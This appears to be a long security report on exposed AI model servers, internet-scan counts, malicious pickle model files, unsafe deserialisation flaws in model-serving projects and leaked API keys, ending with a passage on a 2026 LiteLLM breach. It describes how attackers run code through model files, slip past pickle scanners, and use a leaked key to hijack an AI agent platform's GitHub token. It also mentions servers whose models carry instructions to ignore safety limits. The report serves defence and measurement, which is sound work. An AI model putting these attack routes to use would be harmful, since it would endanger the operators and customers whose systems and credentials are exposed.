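Some security companies consider a missing login a critical problem even without a bug. The insecurestack post reports that since March 2026, Tenable's scanner has given Ollama servers that allow access without a login a score of 10.0, higher than either score for the memory leak. People can dispute whether a missing login is a vulnerability, as they did with Ray, but Tenable's check doesn't need a CVE entry, so a company that uses it can still find the open server.

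### The harmless hobby server

Someone who runs a free public model on a home computer may see no harm in leaving the server open. The weights are public, the machine holds no customer data, and the owner may not mind paying for a little electricity. Most such servers are also idle much of the time. The insecurestack post reports that, of 254 exposed servers checked in the European Union, only 8 to 12 per cent had a model loaded in memory.

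This reply is largely right about the model. SentinelLABS objects that criminals could use open servers to write spam and phishing messages for free and without commercial providers' monitoring. That is plausible, but it cites evidence of abuse on commercial platforms, not of spam traced to open Ollama servers. It also warns that attackers could disguise their traffic by sending it through home connections, which websites tend to trust. An ordinary Ollama server returns text to whoever asked and makes few outside connections of its own, so an attacker would usually need connected tools or control of the machine to do this.

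The reply is much less convincing when it comes to the machine. The 2024 flaw could let a stranger take control of the server and perhaps reach other devices in the home from there. The 2026 flaw could leak an owner's API keys even if the owner had never typed anything private into the model. Keeping the program up to date avoids both flaws, but the owner has to update just as quickly for the next one. An owner who has signed in to the cloud service also risks losing paid usage.

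Outsiders can't tell which servers are hobby projects, either. As the insecurestack post points out, a student's experiment and a company's customer service may look identical. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16 to 19 per cent of the machines, depending on the method, which makes their owners harder to find and warn. An isolated, updated computer with a public model and no credentials probably does little harm, but its owner also gains little from leaving it open to everyone.

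### How to close an open server

The simplest fix is to bind Ollama to 127.0.0.1 again and remove any port forwarding, tunnel or proxy that the operator doesn't need. In Docker, the operator adds 127.0.0.1 to the setting that publishes the port, or makes that address the default for all containers. Docker versions before 28.0.0 also need an update, because they can let other machines on the same local network reach ports published only to localhost.

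NCC Group's *Technical Advisory Ollama DNS Rebinding Attack CVE-2024-28224* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page reach Ollama through a browser on the same machine, even when Ollama accepted only local connections. Ray later had a similar browser flaw. Servers restricted to local connections therefore still need updates.

If other machines need to use the model, the operator can put an authenticating reverse proxy in front of it, which rejects every request without a valid credential. Ollama should still listen only on 127.0.0.1, with the proxy on the same machine, so that callers cannot bypass the proxy and connect to Ollama directly. The proxy should expose only the functions that callers need, which for the furniture shop's website means generating text. For a few known users, the operator can instead restrict access with a virtual private network, which admits only approved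 devices.

Cisco and Pillar both recommend rate limits, which cap how many requests a caller can make in a given time. The limits keep one user, or a thief with a stolen key, from occupying the hardware or running up a large bill. They can't replace a login, because a limit high enough for a busy chatbot might well allow the traffic GreyNoise saw from its two busy addresses, which averaged only about five sessions a minute between them. The operator should then check that a request to list the models fails when it is sent from outside the network without a credential.

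## How many AI servers are exposed, and what the counts show

Totals from internet-wide scans are the main evidence of how common exposed AI servers are. The scans send requests to billions of addresses, much as an operator can test a single model server from outside its network. Counts of Ollama servers for 2025 range from about 10,600 to about 230,000, mostly because researchers counted different things.

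### How a scan identifies a product

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their employer, the scanning company Censys, finds services in two stages. First, its machines send a short connection request to an address and port and note whether anything replies. They then connect to whatever replied, identify the type of service, and record details such as the page title and software version. Censys checks about 200 ports on every address each day. A full pass over all of the roughly 65,000 ports takes nine months, so Censys also uses statistical models to predict where else services are likely to be.

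An open port does not prove that a particular program is using it. Ollama is easy to recognise because it returns the words "Ollama is running" to a browser, but other programs' replies are less distinctive. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI server only if the port is open, the reply matches the product, and the server returns details of a model.

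Hou and colleagues used a quicker method, searching FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, for each program's usual port, page title or reply header. They checked some of the results by hand. Such searches can pick up the wrong program. For example, to find a chat application called Jan, they searched for pages on port 3000 with "Jan" in the title, which an unrelated website could also match.

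### What scans miss and what they count twice

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys sees 98 per cent of services on the ten most popular ports at any given time, but 62 per cent across all ports. The gap matters for Ollama because Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found that more than a quarter of exposed servers were not on the usual port. Some networks also block scanners, and more aggressive scanning leads to more blocking.

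These estimates cover IPv4, the older system of internet addresses. The newer system, IPv6, has too many addresses to scan them all. Xie and colleagues found 281.9 million IPv6 devices and confirmed one exposed Ollama server among them. Most of the devices were routers and similar equipment, which seldom run language models, so the number of AI servers exposed over IPv6 remains unknown.

A scan that reaches a login page doesn't show whether the password is strong or what data the server holds. A total of exposed servers therefore includes some that block unauthorized users.

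Duplicates inflate the totals. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services that shared one web domain and two IP addresses. They suspect an automated hosting set-up, but their total counts each service separately. Home internet providers also sometimes give customers new addresses, so a long study can count the same computer repeatedly.

Decoys (honeypots) are harder to remove from the counts. In September 2025 Censys found Ollama on 21,100 machines in a single day. More than half were in one of Amazon's networks, and over 70 per cent of those offered 49 or more services. No machine at Hetzner, the hosting company with the next-largest number, offered more than 26. A real model server has little reason to run so many services, so Censys suspected many of the Amazon machines were decoys. It excluded every machine with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600. This cut-off is rough, because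 it would miss a decoy that imitates only Ollama. Amazon also hosted 88,257 of the services that Hou and colleagues counted, more than any other company, so decoys may have inflated their total too.

### Which programs answered in April 2025

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services, then sampled some for each of 13 programs and sent them requests without credentials. They left out two other programs that have no standard set of functions to test. Response rates differed between programs, as the results for six of them show.

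| Program | Use | Services found | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | Running models | 155,423 | 309 of 384 (80.5%) |
| Open WebUI | Chatting with models in a browser | 37,242 | 2 of 381 (0.5%) |
| Jupyter Notebook | Running code in a browser | 24,531 | 53 of 379 (14.0%) |
| Gradio | Demonstrating models on a web page | 9,729 | 60 of 370 (16.2%) |
| vLLM | Running models | 6,077 | 10 of 362 (2.8%) |
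| llama.cpp | Running models | 4,234 | 36 of 353 (10.2%) |

If each program's rate applies to all its servers, about 133,000 services would have answered, or 43 per cent of those running the 13 programs. Ollama servers would account for about 125,000 of the 133,000. Without Ollama, the share falls to about 5 per cent. The study is therefore strong evidence that Ollama servers answer requests from strangers, but much weaker evidence about exposed AI servers in general.

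An answer also doesn't always mean that a server is open. The only Jupyter function that answered was one that reveals the version number. The functions for managing files and notebook sessions didn't answer, so the 14 per cent figure isn't evidence that strangers could run code. Conversely, a vLLM server that didn't answer may, as with Ollama, just have lacked the requested model. The Open WebUI rate is also imprecise because it depends on only two answers, and the true share could be several times higher.

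Over 40 per cent of all the services used plain HTTP, and more than 32,000 on Ollama's usual port had no encryption set up, but a scan can't show whether anyone intercepted the traffic.

### Why counts of Ollama differ so much

SentinelLABS and Censys scanned for Ollama over 293 days and recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. They saw 36 per cent of these hosts only once. Another 13 per cent, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76 per cent of all sightings. The number online on any one day was therefore probably far below 175,108.

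FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* cites an even larger count by the security company Trend Micro, which also covered several months.

| Count | Period | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | 155,423 services |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 hosts seen at least once |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 21,100 hosts, or 10,600 without likely decoys |
| Trend Micro, cited by FoxxeLabs | September to December 2025 | About 230,000, of which over 113,000 confirmed |

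The length of the study explains much of the gap, but not why Hou and colleagues' figure, which is a snapshot, is seven times as high as Censys' unfiltered count. The main reason may be that Censys counted machines by IP address and left out servers it found through web names, while Hou and colleagues counted every service. Decoys and duplicates may account for some of the rest. Outdated entries in FOFA can't be the main reason, because four-fifths of the sampled servers answered. LeakIX's count of 12,269 in February 2026 is close to Censys' lower figure, which makes a total of tens of thousands at a time more plausible than hundreds of thousands.

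### Why counts of Ray range from hundreds to over 200,000

Estimates for Ray differ even more. Censys counted 315 affected hosts in March 2024, Hou and colleagues found 365 services in April 2025, and Oligo reported more than 200,000 exposed servers in November 2025.

Hou and colleagues searched for pages on port 8000 with the title "Ray Serve". Ray Serve is the part of Ray that answers requests to a finished model, so a cluster that only trains models doesn't need it. A cluster that runs it may serve other programs and have no web page with that title, so they probably missed most Ray clusters. The Censys figure is for Ray's dashboard, which is closer to what the ShadowRay attackers used.

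Oligo's total included honeypots, and security companies had good reason to set up more of them after the first ShadowRay campaign. The total also looks high compared with a broader count. According to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026), Censys found only 164,088 IP addresses with any of the 44 AI-related products it tracked in October 2025, a month before Oligo's report. If Ray was one of those products, the two companies must have counted very differently. Some real growth is possible, but the difference between 315 and 200,000 can't measure it.

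### What grew by 63 per cent

The Censys total for the 44 products reached 267,915 by July 2026, a rise of 63 per cent in nine months. Censys (2026) announced the increase when it published its annual internet report in October.

In an earlier preview of the report, Censys (2026) counted about 294,000 addresses across 43 products, up from about 183,000 addresses. The final report gives a lower total, and the reason is unclear. A correction dated 27 August removed hosts that were probably not real industrial control systems, but it did not mention AI software. Censys may also have removed suspected decoys from the AI count. A change in the list of products is a less likely explanation, since the final report covers one more product than the preview. The revision lowered the starting and ending totals by similar proportions, so the growth rate hardly changed.

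A large part of the growth came from one new product. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, first shipped with a control panel on 5 January 2026. Pogorelec reports that Censys saw two exposed panels six days later, and that there were 85,478 by 7 April. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) gives the final report's count as more than 54,000. If that figure is also from July, the number of visible panels had fallen by over 30,000 since April, and the rest could account for about half of the overall increase. Without OpenClaw, the total would still have grown by roughly 30 per cent, or more if some of the same machines also ran other products on the list.

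The most common product was n8n, with 113,926 servers, more than 40 per cent of the July total. It automates tasks by connecting programs to each other, and it was a general automation tool before its maker promoted it for AI, so some of these servers may not use AI. The headline figure therefore covers much more than model servers. Censys reported in the preview that smaller products had also grown quickly, with exposed LiteLLM gateways nearly doubling in nine months and Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, growing by 169 per cent.

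### From 113,926 n8n servers to 77,000 with a critical flaw

An n8n server stores credentials for the services it connects, so a flaw in one can affect many other systems. In *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, Hinton (2026) reports that Censys could read the software version on 89 per cent of the exposed servers. Of those, 76 per cent ran a version with at least one critical flaw. The number of affected servers follows from these figures:

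113,926 × 0.89 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000

This count covers servers running an affected version, and an attacker might not be able to exploit all of them. Censys compared version numbers with published flaws and did not try to break in. Xie and colleagues warn that this method can overstate the danger, because a supplier may have patched an old version without changing its number. Exploiting a flaw may also require an account that the attacker doesn't have. About a third of the n8n servers were behind a proxy that might block the attack, and some servers may be decoys.

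Excluding the flaws that can be exploited only under particular settings made little difference, and Censys still counted 75.9 per cent of servers as affected.

The number of vulnerable servers could also be higher than 77,000. The calculation leaves out the 11 per cent of servers whose version Censys could not read, and it covers only critical flaws that became public between December 2025 and May 2026. The typical server was 103 releases behind, which amounts to about four months, so an operator who updates n8n every few months can easily miss a critical fix.

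### Prevalence and harm

None of these counts shows what share of AI servers is exposed. To calculate that, researchers would need to know how many servers run privately, which an outside scan can't detect. A rise in exposed servers may mean that operators have become more careless, or only that more people run the software, including newer products such as OpenClaw.

The best evidence of possible misuse comes from tests that sent prompts to the models. Censys sent two harmless questions to every model listed on the 10,600 Ollama servers it found, and about 1,500 servers answered at least one. In another test that FoxxeLabs describes, more than 5,200 Ollama servers were each sent a single prompt, and 31 per cent answered. The servers that didn't answer weren't necessarily safe, because they may have been too slow or temporarily unable to run a model.

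Attackers probably have most to gain from servers that stay online. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 hosts that ran models and were available 87 per cent of the time on average. It also found at least 201 hosts with standard instructions for the model to ignore safety limits. These instructions don't prove an intrusion, because the owners may have wanted an unrestricted model for themselves.

Measuring harm would require server logs, cloud bills or reports from victims. The honeypot studies and the ShadowRay investigations show that attackers look for exposed AI servers and take over some of them, but those cases can't be combined with the count of 267,915 to estimate the number of victims.

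## Model files and messages that run code when loaded

An attacker who can't connect to any of the furniture shop's machines may still be able to run programs on one if the engineer downloads and opens a file the attacker wrote. The shop's chatbot is built on a published model, and in some formats a model file contains both weights and instructions that the computer carries out while loading the file.

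### How a pickle file runs code

A running program keeps a model in memory as objects, which bundle data with functions. To save the objects, the program converts them into a sequence of bytes, and converting the bytes back into objects is called deserialisation. Python's built-in format for this is pickle, which is also the default for saving PyTorch weights, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*.

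A pickle file is a list of steps for building an object, and a small interpreter inside Python follows them in order. Most steps are routine, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. Others look up a function by name and call it with values from the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a library whose saved models name a function that reads weights from disk. When someone loads one of these models, Python calls the function and puts the result in the model.

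Pickle works this way because Python can't know in advance how to rebuild every kind of object, so programmers can choose a function that does it. The interpreter doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with models. A file could contain these steps:

1. Find Python's built-in function `print`.
2. Take the text "Hello from the model file".
3. Call the function with the text.
4. Stop, and return whatever the function returned.

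Anyone who loads this file sees the greeting on the screen but gets no model, because `print` returns an empty value. An attacker would instead name a function that starts other programs, and it would run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file. On the shop's notebook machine, those permissions include access to the storage key and the customers' chats. Inspecting the model after loading is too late, because the function has already run. The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns that the module "is not secure" and tells programmers to unpickle only data they trust.

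Kellas and colleagues report that researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open reverse shells, and that almost all malicious models on the site use the pickle format. Some of these models may be researchers' experiments. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes the model goober2, which tried to open a reverse shell, but it and many other flagged models apparently came from a South Korean research network.

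### Formats that hold only numbers and labels

Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer format for weights. A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, size and position of each block of numbers, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader copies them into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function.

The loader can still contain errors, as Ollama's did when it used the length stated in a model file without checking it. But an attacker would have to find such an error first, whereas pickle runs code by design. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* also reports that safetensors files load about 100 times faster than PyTorch's older format on a CPU.

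Two surveys of Hugging Face give very different figures for how common pickle still is. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in 44.9 per cent of 16,661 repositories (folders of files that a publisher shares) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 repositories of similar popularity, but covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier survey included older ones. The difference suggests that publishers of new models have largely moved away from pickle, but it doesn't show that the older files have gone. Many repositories also offer the same model in pickle and another format, so a user can still load the pickle version by mistake.

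### Repositories that ship Python code

A safetensors file contains a model's weights but not the code that uses them. For common types of model, a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers already includes that code. The publisher of a new type often puts Python files next to the weights instead, and Transformers downloads and runs them if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch Hub, another site for sharing models, has a similar setting. The downloaded code has the same access to the machine as the user's own programs, so the publisher can make it do anything those programs could, even if the weights are safe.

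An attacker could copy a popular model, alter its code and publish the result as an improved version, or take over a trusted publisher's account and change the original. Users can protect themselves from later changes by pinning a revision, which means always downloading the same version. This helps only if that version is harmless, so someone has to read its code first.

Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, measured how often repositories on five platforms ship code that runs when a model is loaded. They collected about 2.4 million repositories and looked for a "custom code" tag or for file names that the loading libraries recognise. They then traced which Python files could run during loading, which reduced the set from 128,487 files to 67,009. They scanned these with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, which search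 source code for risky patterns, and with YARA, which searches files for known signs of malware.

| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Flagged by Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | None | 11.5% |
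| OpenMMLab | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | None | 75.0% |

Custom code is therefore rare as a share of all models, but about 46,000 repositories have it. Fewer may need it, because the count included any repository containing a file with one of the listed names. The 100 per cent figures mean little, since OpenMMLab has its own loading library and Siddiq and colleagues included all its repositories automatically.

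Most of the flags don't indicate danger. On Hugging Face, 78 per cent of Bandit's findings were `assert` statements, which stop a program when a condition isn't met. The most common serious finding made up 0.06 per cent. Semgrep's most frequent warning was about using NumPy, an ordinary library for calculations, inside PyTorch code. Its warnings about pickle and about running text as code are more relevant, but they show only that a program uses a risky function, not that an attacker can control its input.

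CodeQL's results look even less alarming. Over 98 per cent of its alerts on Hugging Face concerned timing attacks, in which someone guesses a secret from how long a program takes to compare it with another value. Code that loads a language model seldom compares passwords, but it constantly handles "tokens", meaning pieces of text, and a scanner that identifies secrets by variable names could easily mistake these for secrets. The same mistake may explain some of the 10,097 hard-coded passwords that Bandit reported.

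In the search for malware, 83 per cent of YARA's matches on Hugging Face were for a file format used in 3D design. Others were for code that may detect whether it is running on a virtual machine, which malware sometimes does to avoid analysis. Siddiq and colleagues acknowledge that such matches are not clear evidence of malware, but their conclusion calls them malicious code. They cite an earlier finding that Bandit is right about 91 per cent of the time, but an `assert` statement is harmless even when Bandit identifies it correctly. The study is weak evidence of how many repositories would do harm, though it is good evidence of how many can run code on a user's machine.

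Siddiq and colleagues also compared what the five platforms did about the risk as of October 2025. Hugging Face scanned every upload automatically, and OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand. The researchers found no documented scanning of uploads at the other three. None of the five ran custom code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In online discussions, some developers wrongly assumed that the setting only let the library read descriptive information about the model.

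### ShadowMQ: one flaw in six projects

Pickled data can also arrive as a network message. When a large model runs on several machines, the parts of the model server have to send each other work and results, and many servers use a messaging library called ZeroMQ to do this. Its Python version, pyzmq, has a function that receives a message and immediately unpickles it, which is safe only if no outsider can send or alter messages.

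In 2024 Oligo, which discovered the attacks on Ray, found this function in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications with its Llama models. The default component for running a model accepted pickled messages without authentication, so anyone who could reach its port could run code on the machine. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, the company reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September, and Meta released a fixed version on 10 October. The fix replaced pickle with JSON, a text format that holds only data.

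Meta gave the flaw a severity score of 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3. The maintainer of pyzmq said the function was only for trusted sources and that Meta had "made an unsafe choice". Anyscale defended Ray in a similar way, but pyzmq's developers responded faster, adding a clear warning and making their examples safer.

Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ. Their developers responded in different ways.

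| Project | CVE number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unfixed, but the newer default engine is unaffected |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that each message comes from a holder of a shared key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
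| SGLang | None listed | Made incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None listed | No fix by November 2025 |

Accounts differ on whether the flaw in vLLM was fixed. Oligo Security lists it as fixed because vLLM had switched to a new engine (the part that runs the model). But the official record, MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), states that the maintainers "have decided not to fix this issue". They considered a fix too invasive for the old engine, which was already off by default, and told anyone still using it to secure their network. The Hacker News also reports that the flaw was avoided rather than fixed.

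The evidence of copying is strong for two of the projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Oligo traced Modular's code to both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo doesn't trace the other projects' code in this way. The Hacker News calls Meta's flaw the root cause, but Oligo's account doesn't show that vLLM or NVIDIA copied from Meta. Several teams may have independently used the same convenience function, which had been in pyzmq for about eight years and had little warning in its documentation.

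When several projects share copied code that contains a flaw, a fix in one project doesn't repair the others. A CVE entry lists the affected product, so a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of vLLM won't warn a company that runs SGLang. Finding the other copies requires searching other projects for the same lines, as Oligo did.

Most of the flaws were harder to exploit than the word "critical" suggests. The vLLM flaw affected only models spread over several machines on the old engine, and an attacker first had to take over the main machine or redirect traffic on the network. NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* limits the Modular flaw to servers with an experimental feature switched on, and GCVE (2025) describes the NVIDIA flaw as requiring local access. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to model servers, but many other programs use ZeroMQ,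 so the total isn't a count of vulnerable servers. Oligo demonstrated attacks on two of the products and reported none by criminals.

This kind of flaw is more useful to an intruder who has already broken into one machine in a cluster, because they can take over the others by sending them messages that run code when unpickled.

In March 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, published two more flaws in SGLang. In both, the program unpickled network messages without authentication. Version 0.5.10 fixed them. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported another, in a part of the program that keeps backups. No patch was available then, and the maintainers had not replied to CERT/CC. They had begun to move the program to msgpack, but pickle was still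 the default. Repairing one component at a time had left the same mistake in others. NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM had a similar problem, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) records unsafe deserialisation in a different component.

### Scanning files for malicious pickles

A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them. The simplest scanners list the functions the file refers to and check them against a blocklist of dangerous ones. Hugging Face uses such a tool, PickleScan, and displays the result next to the file.

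A blocklist can't be complete, because Python and its libraries contain too many functions to list and keep gaining more. An attacker needs only one function missing from the list, or an indirect way to reach a listed one. Kellas and colleagues built a model using each method, and both models passed two leading scanners.

A scanner may also read a file differently from the program that later loads it. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had missed, probably because of unusual compression. PickleScan also had trouble with damaged files because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous content. Python carries out each step as it reads it, so malicious code at the start of a file can run before Python reaches the damage.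 Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on seven files whose packaging hid the pickle, and none of the scanners could scan any of the files.

Scanners also raise false alarms. In the same study, PickleScan flagged 177 of 697 harmless models, or about a quarter. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all of them, because by default it accepts only a handful of basic functions. All 21 files in the survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" turned out to be harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose function also found in attacks. About a third of the files with a scan result carried the milder label "caution", and people who see a warning that often will probably stop reading it.

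DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, checks both which functions a file names and how it uses them. It follows the steps of the pickle without executing the risky ones, then passes the relevant part to a language model, which classifies whether it looks like normal loading. In their test, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, although Qin and colleagues also assembled the test and included attacks they had discovered. The language model's input includes text written by the file's author, so an attacker could try to mislead it.

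None of this protects a user who agrees to run custom code. Siddiq and colleagues also tried PickleScan and three similar tools on the repositories in their study. The tools reported nothing in the Python code that runs during loading, because they mainly examine saved model files.

### Restricted loading and its 2025 flaw

A loader can allow only functions known to be safe, rather than blocking those known to be dangerous. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes such an allowlist, which developers can switch on with one line of code. PyTorch's own allowlist, the `weights_only` setting, has been on by default since version 2.6 and permits a small set of functions needed to rebuild weights.

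An allowlist blocks every function it doesn't name, but the loader that enforces it can still contain errors. In April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) recorded one in PyTorch, with a severity score of 9.3, that let a malicious file run code in versions up to 2.5.1 even with `weights_only` switched on. Ji'an Zhou, who found the error, noted in the advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had treated this setting as safe. Users who had followed that advice were therefore at risk until they installed version 2.6.0, which fixed the error. Action1's *CVE-2026-15969* reports that attackers could also bypass a restricted loader that SGLang had added.

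Allowlists also reject harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and 15.4 per cent had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would not load. The user can add the missing functions to the list, but has to work out which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this to load its own models, so a user may lose the protection without changing any setting.

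Kellas and colleagues' tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allowlist for each library by analysing which functions its models need. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their test and loaded 79.8 per cent of the 252 harmless ones. This is better than using one list for every library, but a company whose harmless model won't load will be tempted to switch the tool off. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in harmful ways, though Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

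### Signing and isolation

A digital signature lets the user check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Hugging Face recommends paying attention to signatures and using models only from trusted sources. Signing protects against tampering on the way to the user, and against an attacker who takes over a publisher's account without getting the signing key. It doesn't make the contents safe, because a malicious publisher can sign a malicious file. Similarly, Hugging Face's "verified" badges confirm an organisation's identity, not that anyone has inspected its models.

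NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM applies the same idea to messages. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the receiver rejects any message whose code is wrong. This blocks attackers on the network who lack the key, but not an intruder who has taken over a machine that holds it. Replacing pickle, as Meta and Modular did, removes that danger as well.

Isolation limits the damage when other defences fail. The furniture shop's engineer could open a downloaded model on a separate virtual machine that has no storage key, no customer chats and no connection to the internal network. Malicious code in the file would then have little to steal. A container doesn't protect the storage key if the engineer passes the key into it, as people often do for convenience. Isolation is harder to maintain once the model goes into service, because the chatbot has to receive customers'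 questions and may need other company data. Isolation is therefore most useful for testing a model, or for converting it to a safer format before it reaches the main server.

### The case for keeping pickle

One argument for pickle is that it saves almost any Python object without extra work. This is useful in research, where a model's structure changes often and a training run may need to save much more than the weights. Many old files also use pickle. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face offered only pickle models, and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel were available only in pickle format. Converting them takes effort and sometimes fails. Changing existing software can also take considerable work, as vLLM's maintainers found when they decided against repairing their old engine.

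These are good reasons not to ban pickle immediately, but they don't justify using it for newly published weights. It is convenient for the person who saves the file but puts everyone who loads it at risk. A publisher can convert a model once for all its users and is most likely to notice if the conversion goes wrong. The publisher should then remove the pickle version, or at least add a clear warning, because some programs will otherwise keep loading it.

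Conversion to safetensors has to happen in isolation, because the converter opens the pickle file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot that does this conversion on Hugging Face.

Using pickle is easier to justify for files that never leave the team that made them. If the shop's engineer saves a half-finished training run and loads it the next day, the engineer is loading their own file. But this is safe only if nobody else can overwrite the file. An intruder with the shop's storage key could replace it with a malicious one and take control of whichever machine loaded it next.

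## Passwords and API keys left in code, configuration files and datasets

A stranger who has the furniture shop's storage key can get into the storage without finding an open server or persuading the engineer to load a malicious file. The key is a line of text, so an engineer can easily paste it into code or a message, and it is very hard to remove every copy once it has spread.

### How a key becomes public

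The engineer creates the key on the storage company's website, and the company records the key and what it permits. The engineer then pastes it into the notebook's code, because this takes a few seconds and works immediately, and plans to move it somewhere safer later.

A Jupyter notebook can keep a key after an engineer removes it from the code, because the file also stores the code's output. If the engineer printed the connection settings to find out why a download failed, the key stays in the output until someone clears the output or reruns that part of the notebook. Printing can leak the key this way even if the engineer stores it outside the notebook. Jupyter also saves earlier copies of the notebook, called checkpoints, in a hidden folder, and these may still contain the key.

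Configuration files also often contain secrets. The shop's gateway needs a file that lists its models, and that file may include the API key for each one. Engineers often share such files so that colleagues can run the same set-up, and they can easily overlook the keys among the other settings.

The engineer then saves the project with Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. When the engineer uploads the project to a site such as GitHub, the earlier commits go with it. Anyone can copy a public repository. A private one is safer, but every colleague with access can read the key, and so can an intruder who takes over one of their accounts.

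Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, so a program can find them in large amounts of public code without understanding what the code does. Both defenders and thieves can use such programs. A thief who finds a key will usually check what it gives access to before using or selling it.

### Why deleting the file leaves the key working

Suppose the engineer notices the mistake, deletes the key from the file and makes a new commit. The key is still in the project's history, where any visitor can see it. The engineer can replace the public history with one that never contained the key, which Git users call a force push. This doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded, or forks (other users' copies on the same site). The site may also keep the overwritten commit and show it to anyone who knows its ID.

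Software can also copy a key without anyone pasting it. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway that affected some operators who had added their own checks on requests. The gateway could write the request's API key, in readable form, into its spending logs and the records that engineers use to trace faults. An affected company that had removed every key from its code could still have had keys in a monitoring system that many of its staff could read.

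Even if the engineer could find and erase every other copy, the key would still work for anyone who had written it down, because the storage company only checks the key against its own records. The engineer therefore has to revoke the key by telling the company to stop accepting it.

People put off revoking a leaked key because doing so breaks every program that uses it, and a small team may not remember which programs those are. An engineer can avoid the interruption by rotating the key, which means creating a second key, moving the programs to it, and then revoking the first. But the programs keep working once they have the new key, so nothing reminds the engineer to revoke the old one. If the engineer forgets, anyone who finds the leaked key can still use it.

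### The LiteLLM attack of October 2026

On 27 May 2026 LiteLLM, the company behind the gateway of the same name, accidentally published a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to its Agent Platform, an experimental system that lets AI agents propose changes to code. According to the company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the team quickly noticed the error and overwrote the commit with a force push. The team also identified the exposed keys that needed to be revoked, but nobody revoked the master key.

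The key kept working for another 136 days. The company's account of the attack links to the overwritten commit by its number, which suggests GitHub still held a copy in October. The attacker may have copied the key in May or found the old commit months later, but revoking the key would have prevented the attack in either case.

On 10 October, the attacker used the key to get into the Agent Platform. LiteLLM had given the platform a GitHub token so that its agents could propose changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had limited what it could do. A dedicated account that could only propose changes to a few repositories would have been enough. The attacker copied the token and gained an owner's access to every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to reconfirm their identity before sensitive actions, but according to Wang this type of token is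 exempt from that check.

That evening the attacker added code to temporary versions of two internal repositories. The code made LiteLLM's automated build system send out the credentials it held, including two engineers' GitHub tokens. The attacker deleted the build records minutes later, as The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes. The attacker also obtained tokens for several other internal systems and searched those systems for more credentials, mainly keys to commercial AI models.

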